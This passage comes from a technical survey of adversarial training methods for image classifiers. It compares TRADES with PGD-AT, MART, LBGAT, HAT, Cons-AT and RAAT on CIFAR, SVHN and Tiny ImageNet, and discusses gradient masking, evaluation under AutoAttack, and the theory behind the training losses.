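At the same training radius, TRADES is 1.11 points more robust than PGD-AT without the extra images and 1.04 points more robust with them. The 1.11-point gain is almost five times the 0.23-point standard deviation that Gowal and colleagues measured over ten PGD-AT runs. The TRADES figure comes from the better of two runs, but if TRADES varies as much as PGD-AT, picking the better run would add only about 0.1 points on average. The gain is therefore probably real, though small.

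The choice of attack helps explain why this result differs from the earlier one. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the same two networks are practically tied, at 53.87% for PGD-AT and 53.85% for TRADES. The gap appears only under the stronger attack, which Rice and colleagues did not use.

### A better frontier or a different point on it?

TRADES also loses clean accuracy, 2.11 points without the extra images and 2.57 with them. A method moves the frontier if it raises robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, or clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy. If it gains on one measure and loses on the other, it may only be at a different point on the same frontier.

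PGD-AT can similarly trade clean accuracy for robustness by training at a larger radius than the one used in the test. At 9.6/255 without extra images, it is 0.86 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images and only 0.10 points less robust. Neither difference is large enough to separate the methods. Clean accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 1.20 points over the ten PGD-AT runs at 8/255, and it was lower at 8.8/255 than at 9.6/255, although a smaller radius should reduce it less. In this setting, there is no evidence that TRADES achieves a better trade-off than PGD-AT.

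With the extra images, the case for TRADES is a little better. Increasing the PGD-AT radius from 8/255 to 9.6/255 lowers clean accuracy by 1.54 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.36 points, nearly all of it by 8.8/255. TRADES lowers clean accuracy by another 1.03 points and raises robust accuracy by another 0.68. It may therefore reach a level of robustness that PGD-AT can't reach by changing the radius. Showing this would require repeated runs at several values of β and several radii.

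Gowal and colleagues found that TRADES did not benefit in the same way from a larger radius, perhaps because β already controls the balance. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) found that when ResNet-18s were trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack stopped improving once β exceeded 9, while clean accuracy continued to fall.

### Results on other datasets

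The lead on CIFAR-10 does not carry over reliably to other datasets. The first three rows below come from *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which trained both methods as baselines for a learned attack. The SVHN row comes from Dong and colleagues. All robust accuracies are under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | PGD-AT clean | PGD-AT robust | TRADES clean | TRADES robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
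| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.17% | 51.69% | 85.72% | 53.40% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 60.89% | 27.86% | 58.61% | 25.94% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 43.98% | 13.78% | 39.16% | 12.32% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 89.00% | 46.61% | 90.88% | 40.36% |

TRADES does better than plain adversarial training on both measures on CIFAR-10, and worse on both on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. But Jia and colleagues trained each baseline with the settings from its original paper, which may partly explain the differences. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that TRADES improves the trade-off, and the other two results don't prove that TRADES is unsuited to problems with many classes.

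On SVHN, TRADES has higher robust accuracy than PGD-AT under PGD-10 (59.50% against 54.51%) but is six points behind under AutoAttack. The accuracy of TRADES drops 19 points between the two attacks, which suggests that the network's gradients may be a poor guide for PGD.

### When TRADES only looks robust

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, investigated such gaps by training ResNet-18s repeatedly with different random seeds. On CIFAR-100, with β = 3, batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1, two runs with identical settings gave these results:

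| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network looks better if judged only on clean accuracy and PGD-10, but it is about half as robust as the other. PGD-based early stopping makes the problem worse because it tends to select the checkpoints whose robustness PGD overestimates most.

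Square Attack gives the clearest sign of gradient masking. Because it uses no gradients, it should find fewer adversarial examples than PGD. In the unstable run it found many more. Li and colleagues therefore classed a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

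| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A higher learning rate also increased the risk of instability. With β = 3 and batches of 128, none of the runs was unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, but all ten were at 0.05. The number of classes also seemed to matter. With β = 1 and batches of 256, one of six runs was unstable on CIFAR-10, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100 and two of three on Tiny ImageNet. At β = 3, all three runs on Tiny ImageNet were unstable, compared with none of the six on CIFAR-10.

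These experiments kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual and probably exaggerates the problem. When Li and colleagues lowered it during training on CIFAR-100, all three runs with β = 3 and all three with β = 6 were stable. The three with β = 1 still failed, averaging 28.80% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 4.82% under AutoAttack.

So the usual setting of β = 6 seems fairly safe, but low values need a check with AutoAttack. That includes one of the best results in the original paper, where TRADES with β = 1 beat PGD-AT on both clean and robust accuracy. This would be a better frontier, but the robust accuracy was measured with PGD-20. Masking was uncommon on CIFAR-10 even at β = 1, so the result may hold, but it still needs an AutoAttack figure.

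Li and colleagues confirmed the masking in two other ways. They plotted the loss around individual images and found a jagged surface for the unstable network, where PGD can easily get stuck. They also measured how far each attack was from finishing, using the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an image $x$ and its perturbed copy $x^k$ after $k$ steps, this is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\langle x + \delta - x^k,\; \nabla \ell(x^k)\big\rangle = \epsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x^k)\|_1 - \big\langle x^k - x,\; \nabla \ell(x^k)\big\rangle,$$

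where $\ell$ is the attacker's loss. A pixel value that PGD has already pushed to the limit in the direction of its gradient adds nothing. One stuck at the opposite limit adds $2\epsilon$ times the size of its gradient. A value near zero therefore means that the gradient offers no further progress within the radius, while a high value means that PGD has stopped in a poor place. In the unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply within a single epoch, although accuracy under PGD-10 barely changed.

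Training records suggest that the consistency penalty is the source. In the epoch where one run became unstable, the penalty's gradient spiked in several batches while the gradient of the clean cross-entropy stayed fairly steady. In some later epochs, the network classified perturbed training images more accurately than clean ones, so the training attack was no longer working. Li and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to the attack. The penalty only compares two predictions, and a network can lower it by making the loss surface so rough that ten PGD steps fail to find a harmful perturbation. Adversarial logit pairing also compares two sets of outputs and had similar problems.

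Some unstable runs recovered without intervention after a large weight update that briefly lowered clean training accuracy. The proposed remedy tries to cause such an update. After each epoch, it measures FOSC on held-out images. If FOSC exceeds a threshold, it rejects that checkpoint and adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch.

This change raised the affected runs' average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of regular runs, while their PGD-10 accuracy fell from 27.63% to 24.50%. It therefore restores TRADES's normal robustness but doesn't increase it. AWP, which perturbs the network's weights during training, did not prevent the instability.

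### How GAIRAT misled PGD

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, shows how much a weak evaluation can distort a comparison. It counts how many PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify each image, then gives more weight in the loss to images that take fewer steps. This is meant to concentrate training on images near the decision boundary.

Jia and colleagues measured 59.54% robust accuracy for GAIRAT under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, about 4.5 points above PGD-AT and 3.4 above TRADES. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 40.30%, more than 11 points below PGD-AT and 13 below TRADES. Increasing the PGD steps to 50 would not have revealed the problem, because GAIRAT's accuracy was still 58.74%. The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that it defends well against PGD but not equally well against every attack.

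In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) attacked GAIRAT with a version of PGD that multiplies the network's logits by 10 before calculating the cross-entropy that guides the attack. GAIRAT's robust accuracy was 43.89% under this attack, compared with the 53.76% reported in its own paper. The same change made PGD less effective against PGD-AT.

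Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger gradients, but PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so a change in direction probably matters more. For example, if the correct class has a logit of 1.0 and the other two have logits of 0.9 and 0.5, the cross-entropy gradient puts about 60% of its upward push on the runner-up and 40% on the third class. Multiplying the logits by 10 puts 98% of that push on the runner-up, which is the easiest class to reach. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that GAIRAT's robust accuracy also tended to fall in that paper's scaling tests.

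### Why the two losses train differently

Wu and colleagues argue that TRADES is easier to optimise than PGD-AT because it splits one hard task into two easier ones. If $y$ is the list that gives the correct class a probability of 1, both losses can be written with the KL divergence:

$$L_{\text{PGD-AT}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(y\,\|\,p(x')\big), \qquad L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(y\,\|\,p(x)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

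The KL divergence belongs to a family called Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence takes a convex function $\psi$ and measures how far its value at $p$ lies above the tangent drawn at $q$:

$$\Delta_\psi(p, q) = \psi(p) - \psi(q) - \langle\nabla\psi(q),\, p - q\rangle.$$

Choosing $\psi(p) = \sum_k p_k\log p_k$, the negative entropy, gives the KL divergence. Because $\psi$ is convex, $\mathrm{KL}(y \,\|\, p(x'))$ is at least $\mathrm{KL}(y \,\|\, p(x)) + \mathrm{KL}(p(x) \,\|\, p(x'))$, provided that $p(x)$ lies on the straight line between $p(x')$ and $y$. With two classes, this condition always holds if the perturbed prediction gives the correct class a lower probability than the clean one.

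For example, suppose a model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.4 on the perturbed one. The PGD-AT loss is 0.916. The two parts of the TRADES loss are 0.223 and 0.335, which add up to 0.558 at β = 1.

This argument has limits. With more than two classes, the clean prediction need not lie on the line. At β = 6, the TRADES loss in the example is 2.23, well above the PGD-AT loss. A lower loss also doesn't necessarily make it easier for gradient descent to find good weights.

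Dong and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, so a network could fit them only by memorising each image, and trained WRN-28-10s against ten-step PGD. TRADES with β = 6 reached nearly 100% accuracy on both clean and attacked training images. PGD-AT failed to fit the random labels, even when they changed the network, the optimiser, the radius or the number of attack steps. The network had enough capacity, since TRADES succeeded with the same one.

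TRADES learned the task in stages. In the first 25 epochs, accuracy began to rise on clean training images but not on attacked ones. The clean cross-entropy dominated the gradient at first, and the penalty became important later. PGD-AT had to fit attacked images from the start, and its gradients changed abruptly after tiny changes to the weights.

To test this explanation, Dong and colleagues trained a network on

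$$(1-\gamma)\,L(x, y) + \gamma \max_{x'} L(x', y)$$

and gradually raised $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. The loss ended as plain PGD-AT, but the network now fitted the random labels. This is good evidence that the clean loss helps early in training. It says less about accuracy on new images, because both methods already fit the real CIFAR-10 labels almost perfectly.

Memorisation may also explain robust overfitting. Some images lie so close to the decision boundary that a network shouldn't be fully confident about every perturbed copy, but the training labels still push it to be. Dong and colleagues argue that fitting these labels harms robustness on new images. Two separately trained networks had difficulty with largely the same images, and overfitting did not occur at small perturbation radii, where confident labels are more reasonable.

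They therefore tried temporal ensembling (TE), which keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises perturbed predictions that stray far from it. The results, again for ResNet-18s under AutoAttack, also provide another comparison of the two losses:

| Dataset | PGD-AT + TE clean | PGD-AT + TE robust | TRADES + TE clean | TRADES + TE robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
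| CIFAR-10 | 82.35% | 50.59% | 83.86% | 49.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.45% | 26.30% | 59.35% | 25.27% |
| SVHN | 90.09% | 51.44% | 89.01% | 51.45% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, PGD-AT is now more robust than TRADES but less accurate on clean images. Gowal and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-10, so which loss gives more robustness seems to depend on the rest of the training recipe. On SVHN, TE raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by 11 points under AutoAttack but by only 0.3 under PGD-10. The earlier deficit of TRADES on SVHN was probably due to masking, which a different regulariser could remove, rather than to a fixed disadvantage of the loss.

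## Which other consistency losses improve the balance, and how?

The TRADES penalty has the same weight for every training image and uses the network's own prediction on the clean image as the target. It penalizes any departure from that prediction within the radius, even on ambiguous images. Later losses change one or more of these choices.

### Extra weight on misclassified images

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested whether images that a network already misclassifies matter during adversarial training, since an attack on them has no correct prediction to overturn. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified, along with an equal number that it classified correctly. When they retrained the network without perturbing the misclassified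 group, robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell sharply. Leaving the correctly classified group unperturbed lowered it only slightly. Adding a KL penalty to the loss also helped more on the misclassified images than on the correctly classified ones.

Their method, MART, therefore varies the weight of the penalty from image to image:

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

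The factor $1-p_y(x)$ is close to 1 when the network gives the correct class almost no probability on the clean image, and close to 0 when the network is confidently correct. The two logarithms form a "boosted" cross-entropy, which also grows when any single wrong class gets a high probability. The attack maximises the ordinary cross-entropy, as in PGD-AT.

In the earlier three-class example, the clean prediction is $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the perturbed one is $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$. MART's boosted cross-entropy is then 0.916 + 0.693 = 1.609. Its penalty adds 0.375 at λ = 6, compared with 1.251 in TRADES at β = 6. MART has no cross-entropy on the clean image, so it is unlikely to preserve clean accuracy well.

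In the original tests on a WRN-34-10, MART had 58.56% robust accuracy under PGD-20 and 84.17% clean accuracy, while TRADES had 56.40% and 84.22%. Wang, Zou and colleagues also tried a gradient-free attack, which did no better than PGD, and concluded that MART did not mask gradients. Gowal and colleagues later found that MART often masks them moderately. A WRN-70-16 they trained with MART and extra images had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

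Under those stronger attacks, MART's advantage disappears. Gowal and colleagues found that, without extra images, MART was practically as robust as TRADES but 2.23 points less accurate on clean images. With extra images, MART was 2.09 points more accurate on clean images but 1.20 points less robust.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) compares the losses on a vision transformer, rather than a ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. TRADES reached 86.24% clean accuracy and 41.38% under AutoAttack, while MART reached 75.91% and 44.73%. MART therefore lost about three points of clean accuracy for each point of robustness it gained over TRADES. TRADES with a larger β might have matched MART's robustness while losing less clean accuracy, but the paper reports only one setting of each loss.

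### A better target for the perturbed prediction

Because the TRADES penalty also moves the clean prediction, it can work against the clean cross-entropy. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the clean score of class $k$ is

$$p_k(x)\left[\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')} - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\right].$$

For the correct class in the three-class example, this is 0.246. At β = 6, the penalty therefore pushes the clean score of the correct class down with a strength of 1.47, while the clean cross-entropy pushes it up with a strength of 0.3. A training step on this image alone would make the network less confident in a correct answer.

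Cui, Liu and colleagues, in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, take the target from a second network that sees only clean images. Let $g(x)$ be the logits of this clean network and $f(x')$ those of the robust network on the perturbed image. Their method, LBGAT, trains both networks together on

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x'),\, g(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(g(x), y\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big),$$

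where MSE is the mean squared error, CE is the cross-entropy and the last term is a TRADES penalty on the robust network. With α = 0, the robust network never sees a clean image or a label during the weight update. It learns both from the clean network's logits, which also contain information that a label lacks, for instance that a certain dog looks a little like a cat and nothing like a truck. Cui and colleagues argue that the clean image will end up in the right class too, because it lies within the radius and is easier to classify than the perturbed copy.

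They trained WRN-34-10s with a ResNet-18 as the clean network. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.031:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 48.11% | 62.37% | 22.24% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
| LBGAT, α = 0 | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| LBGAT, α = 6 | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

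On CIFAR-100, LBGAT with α = 0 beats both TRADES networks in clean accuracy and robustness, and its clean accuracy is 13.5 points above that of TRADES with β = 6. On CIFAR-10, it nearly matches the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 1 and matches the robustness of TRADES with β = 6. Because the table includes two values of β, it is better evidence that LBGAT improves the trade-off, rather than moving along it, than a comparison with one TRADES network would be. The CIFAR-10 accuracy of TRADES with β = 1 is only a point lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20 (49.14%), so this network shows little sign of gradient masking.

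Giving the robust network its own cross-entropy term lowered its accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 from 57.55% to 55.50%, so the label seems to interfere with the better target. Sharing convolutional weights between the two networks also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70.03% to 64.89% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.05% to 24.02%. The clean network is needed only during training.

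Jiequan Cui and other colleagues later changed the gradients of the penalty itself, in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023). If $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and perturbed logits, the KL divergence has the same gradients as

$$\frac14\sum_{j,k} p_j(x)\,p_k(x)\big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\big]^2 \;-\; \sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x'),$$

provided that the squared term moves only the clean logits, the cross-entropy moves only the perturbed ones, and the weights $p_j(x)p_k(x)$ stay fixed. The "improved" KL loss lets the squared term move the perturbed logits as well, so the clean prediction no longer has to do all the adjusting in that term. It also replaces the weights with averages over all images of the same class, since a single image's prediction may be wrong.

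### When the same prediction is too much to ask

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, argue that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further away in some directions than a radius of ε requires. Their helper-based training (HAT) adds a term to TRADES:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x+2\delta),\, \hat y\big).$$

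Here δ is the perturbation found by the attack, and $\hat y$ is the class that an ordinary network assigns to $x+\delta$. The helper example, $x+2\delta$, lies outside the radius, so the robust network doesn't have to keep the original label there. Training it to predict $\hat y$ at that point discourages a margin that extends that far.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy for HAT with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, compared with 55.39% and 24.51% for the paper's own TRADES network. The comparison is rough because the HAT figures come from another paper, but HAT appears to trade some robustness for clean accuracy rather than improve both.

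In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang and colleagues (2022) object to the definition of robust error. Suppose an image is a cat with true probability 0.9, and an ambiguous version within the perturbation radius is a cat with probability 0.6. A perfect classifier would output these probabilities, but the KL divergence between them is 0.226, so TRADES at β = 6 would add 1.36 to its loss. A classifier that wrongly gave both images the same probabilities would incur no penalty.

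Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares each perturbed prediction with the true distribution $q$ at the perturbed image, so a perfect classifier has zero error. Nobody knows $q(x')$ for a photograph, but if the distance $D$ obeys the triangle inequality, then

$$D\big(q(x'),p(x')\big) \le D\big(q(x'),q(x)\big) + D\big(q(x),p(x')\big).$$

The distance between $q(x')$ and $q(x)$ doesn't depend on the network, so training can lower an upper bound on the self-consistent error by bringing the network's prediction on the perturbed image closer to the original image's label. This bound relies on the triangle inequality, which the KL divergence doesn't obey, so Pang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with losses based on squared distance.

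The conflict arises when the true probabilities change within the radius. But at 8/255, a person would usually give the same answer for the original and perturbed images, so the conflict probably affects only a minority of photographs. It can't easily explain a ten-point loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Consistency across augmentations

Networks usually train on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proposes a penalty, known as Cons-AT, that compares two such copies after an attack on each. If $\dot x'$ and $\ddot x'$ are the attacked copies, the loss is

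$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(\dot x')\,\|\,p(\ddot x')\big).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric because it averages the KL divergences of the two predictions from their midpoint. The idea is that an attack should push an image towards the same wrong class whether or not the image is mirrored first. TRADES compares a perturbed image only with the unperturbed version of the same image, so a network could keep the penalty low on one crop by learning details that don't carry over to another. Cons-AT was mainly a response to robust overfitting, and *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* also applies the approach to MART.

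When Wang, Ye and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, Cons-AT had 83.42% accuracy on clean images and 47.72% under AutoAttack, while TRADES had 79.67% and 47.62%. With a WRN-28-10, Cons-AT was 1.55 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images but 1.05 points less robust.

### Robust Alignment

Researchers disagree about how to treat images near the decision boundary. GAIRAT gives them extra weight, while HAT and temporal ensembling are meant to make training less strict around them. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested how much these images contribute.

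They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a version of PGD-AT that leaves misclassified images unperturbed. They counted a correctly classified image as a boundary image if an attack with a tenth of the usual radius, 0.8/255, could change its class. These images are very close to the boundary, since 0.8/255 is less than one level on the 0–255 pixel scale. In some runs they reduced the perturbation of the boundary images to 0.8/255 or zero and left the others at full strength. In other runs they did the reverse.

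Weakening the perturbations of images near the decision boundary barely changed robust accuracy, and perturbing them by a suitable amount raised clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images greatly reduced robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues conclude that the network learns little from full perturbations near the boundary, which only make the boundary more complicated and lower clean accuracy.

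They attribute this to a misalignment between the input and the network's internal representation. In a perfectly aligned network, going a fraction μ of the way from an image to its perturbed copy would move the output $h_\xi$ of every layer ξ by the same fraction:

$$h_\xi(x+\mu\delta) - h_\xi(x) = \mu\,\big(h_\xi(x+\delta) - h_\xi(x)\big), \qquad 0\le\mu\le1.$$

The internal representation is therefore allowed to change under attack, as long as the predicted class doesn't. This constraint is looser than the one in TRADES, and the reasoning for it resembles the objection that motivated SCORE.

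#### The interpolation penalty

Training doesn't enforce this condition directly. Wang, Ye and colleagues instead add a penalty called DICAR, short for domain interpolation consistency adversarial regularisation. For two augmented copies $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$ of an image and a random mixing weight $w$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$\mathrm{JS}\Big(p\big(w\dot x' + (1-w)\ddot x'\big)\;\Big\|\; w\,p(\dot x) + (1-w)\,p(\ddot x)\Big).$$

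The procedure attacks both copies and blends them pixel by pixel. If only one copy is mirrored, the blend shows two overlapping images. The network's prediction for the blend should match its predictions for the unattacked copies, blended with the same weight $w$. If those predictions are $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $w$ is 0.5, the target is $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$.

The full method, RAAT, uses PGD-AT's cross-entropy on each perturbed image, but reduces the radius to 0.8/255 for boundary images. It then adds DICAR for images that the network classifies correctly. A variant, RAAT++, replaces the cross-entropy with MART's boosted version and adds MART's penalty. Both attack two copies of each image and also run the weaker attack, so they need considerably more computation than PGD-AT.

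#### Results against TRADES

Each pair below lists clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent, averaged over three runs. TRADES and MART use a penalty weight of 6.

| Dataset and network | PGD-AT | TRADES | MART | Cons-AT | RAAT | RAAT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 79.67 / 47.62 | 77.93 / 46.70 | 83.42 / 47.72 | 83.69 / 47.94 | 79.70 / 47.50 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 85.35 / 51.88 | 82.78 / 50.89 | 86.90 / 50.83 | 87.54 / 51.76 | 82.80 / 52.10 |
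| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 55.39 / 24.51 | 49.83 / 25.00 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 58.53 / 25.65 | 53.12 / 25.32 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.95 / 27.27 | 59.51 / 27.71 | 56.84 / 27.97 | 60.84 / 27.74 | 59.89 / 27.81 | 58.30 / 28.52 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32 / 17.07 | 46.75 / 16.60 | 39.70 / 17.18 | 46.54 / 17.60 | 46.77 / 17.88 | 41.69 / 17.21 |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 47.79 / 20.00 | 51.14 / 20.02 | 45.57 / 21.07 | 50.12 / 20.64 | 49.32 / 21.30 | 47.96 / 22.12 |

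With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT's clean accuracy is four points higher than that of TRADES, and its robust accuracy is 0.32 points higher. But PGD-AT, on which RAAT builds, already has 3.25 points higher clean accuracy than TRADES. Compared with PGD-AT, RAAT's robust accuracy is 0.5 to 1.3 points higher in all six settings, and its clean accuracy is higher in five and practically equal in the sixth. Cons-AT achieves most of these gains too. RAAT's robust accuracy is 0.07 to 0.93 points higher than that of Cons-AT, but its clean accuracy is almost a point lower in two settings.

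Weaker attacks make the gains look larger. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, RAAT leads PGD-AT by 2.74 points under PGD-10 but only 1.20 under AutoAttack. Wang, Ye and colleagues also calculate the improvements they highlight from the better of RAAT and RAAT++, chosen separately for clean accuracy and for each attack, so the improvements don't describe any single network. On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, they highlight 87.54% clean accuracy and 52.10% robust accuracy, but the network with 52.10% robust accuracy has only 82.80% clean accuracy.

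They also added their method to the code of ReBAT, a strong 2023 method that averages weights during training. With a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of the ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.13% to 56.92% and robust accuracy from 27.60% to 28.08%. This suggests that the gains aren't only due to a weak baseline. In the same comparison, RPAT, a 2025 method that also encourages the network's internal representation to change smoothly under perturbation, scores almost the same as ReBAT alone, with 82.27% clean and 50.75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 56.43% and 27.63% on CIFAR-100.

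#### Is misalignment the cause?

RAAT's results are stronger evidence for its method than for its explanation. On CIFAR-10, each of its two changes raised both clean and robust accuracy on its own, but other explanations also predict this. Weaker perturbations bring part of the training closer to ordinary training, which should help clean accuracy anyway. They also avoid forcing a confident label onto perturbed copies that lie well across the boundary, which Dong and colleagues had already linked to robust overfitting.

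Robustness might also be insensitive to how images other than boundary images are perturbed. In the MART experiment, leaving 13% of the training images unperturbed had little effect on robustness as long as the network classified them correctly. Wang, Ye and colleagues don't say how many boundary images they found. If there were few, changing their perturbations would hardly affect robustness, and the comparison group was all the other correctly classified images. A fairer control would weaken the perturbations of a random group of images of the same size as the boundary group.

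They also don't measure the alignment they define, so it is unknown whether RAAT networks are better aligned than PGD-AT networks, or whether better-aligned networks lose less clean accuracy.

Their theory doesn't fill this gap. One theorem shows that DICAR penalises the second and higher derivatives of the network's output, so the output may change steadily but should not curve. However, the proof takes the limit as the adversarial perturbation shrinks to zero, and the derivatives it controls run along the line between the two augmented copies. It therefore gives little information about how the network responds to a perturbation of 8/255. Another theorem uses the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues to show that about $\sqrt d$ unlabelled examples can close the gap between clean and robust error, but RAAT uses only altered copies of its existing images, not additional unlabelled examples.

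### Gains on both measures, and exchanges

This table tallies how each loss compares with TRADES at a penalty weight of 6, or at the single setting reported. It includes only comparisons in which the same researchers trained models with both losses, and the comparisons use AutoAttack or the similar mixture of attacks that Gowal and colleagues used.

| Loss | Comparisons | Both higher | Only clean higher | Only robust higher | Both lower |
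|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBGAT, α = 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LBGAT, α = 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RAAT | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cons-AT | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| RAAT++ | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| MART | 9 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

MART and RAAT++ mostly trade clean accuracy for robustness, and the loss is often large relative to the gain. With a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, MART lowers clean accuracy by seven points and raises robustness by about half a point.

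LBGAT, RAAT and Cons-AT can improve both clean and robust accuracy, though some of the gains in the table are too small to mean much. RAAT's lead in clean accuracy with a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet is 0.02 points, and Cons-AT's lead in robust accuracy with a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 is 0.03. RAAT and Cons-AT clearly improve both measures only with the small ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets. The strongest result here is LBGAT's large gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a WRN-34-10.

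These three losses each add a comparison that TRADES lacks, either with a separate clean network or with another view of the same image. MART only reweights a comparison that TRADES already makes. That may be why MART doesn't improve the trade-off, although no experiment here separates the effect of this difference from that of the methods' other differences.

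## What happens when the attack inside TRADES is changed by hand?

The losses in the previous section mostly kept a standard PGD attack and changed what the network learns from it. Researchers have also tried the reverse, keeping a loss like that of TRADES and changing how training finds the perturbed images. They have meant four different things by a "better" attack:

- A more exact attack gets closer to the true maximum of the same loss, for example by taking more steps.
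- An attack with a different objective climbs another loss, such as the cross-entropy instead of the KL divergence.
- An attack of adjustable strength perturbs some images less than others.
- A cheaper attack aims for similar perturbations with less computation.

Unlike trained attack generators, all of these attacks follow rules that somebody wrote down in advance.

### Why an exact attack should help

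The argument for a more exact attack rests on Danskin's theorem, which Mądry and colleagues used to justify PGD-AT. Let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be a loss that depends on the weights $\theta$ and the perturbation $\delta$, and let

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} g(\theta,\delta)$$

be its worst case. If $g$ is smooth and exactly one perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, the theorem gives

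$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*).$$

Adversarial training can find the worst perturbation $\delta^*$, treat it as a constant and take an ordinary gradient step, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. A small enough step is guaranteed to lower the worst-case loss unless several perturbations tie for the maximum, because then a step that lowers the loss at one of them may raise it at another.

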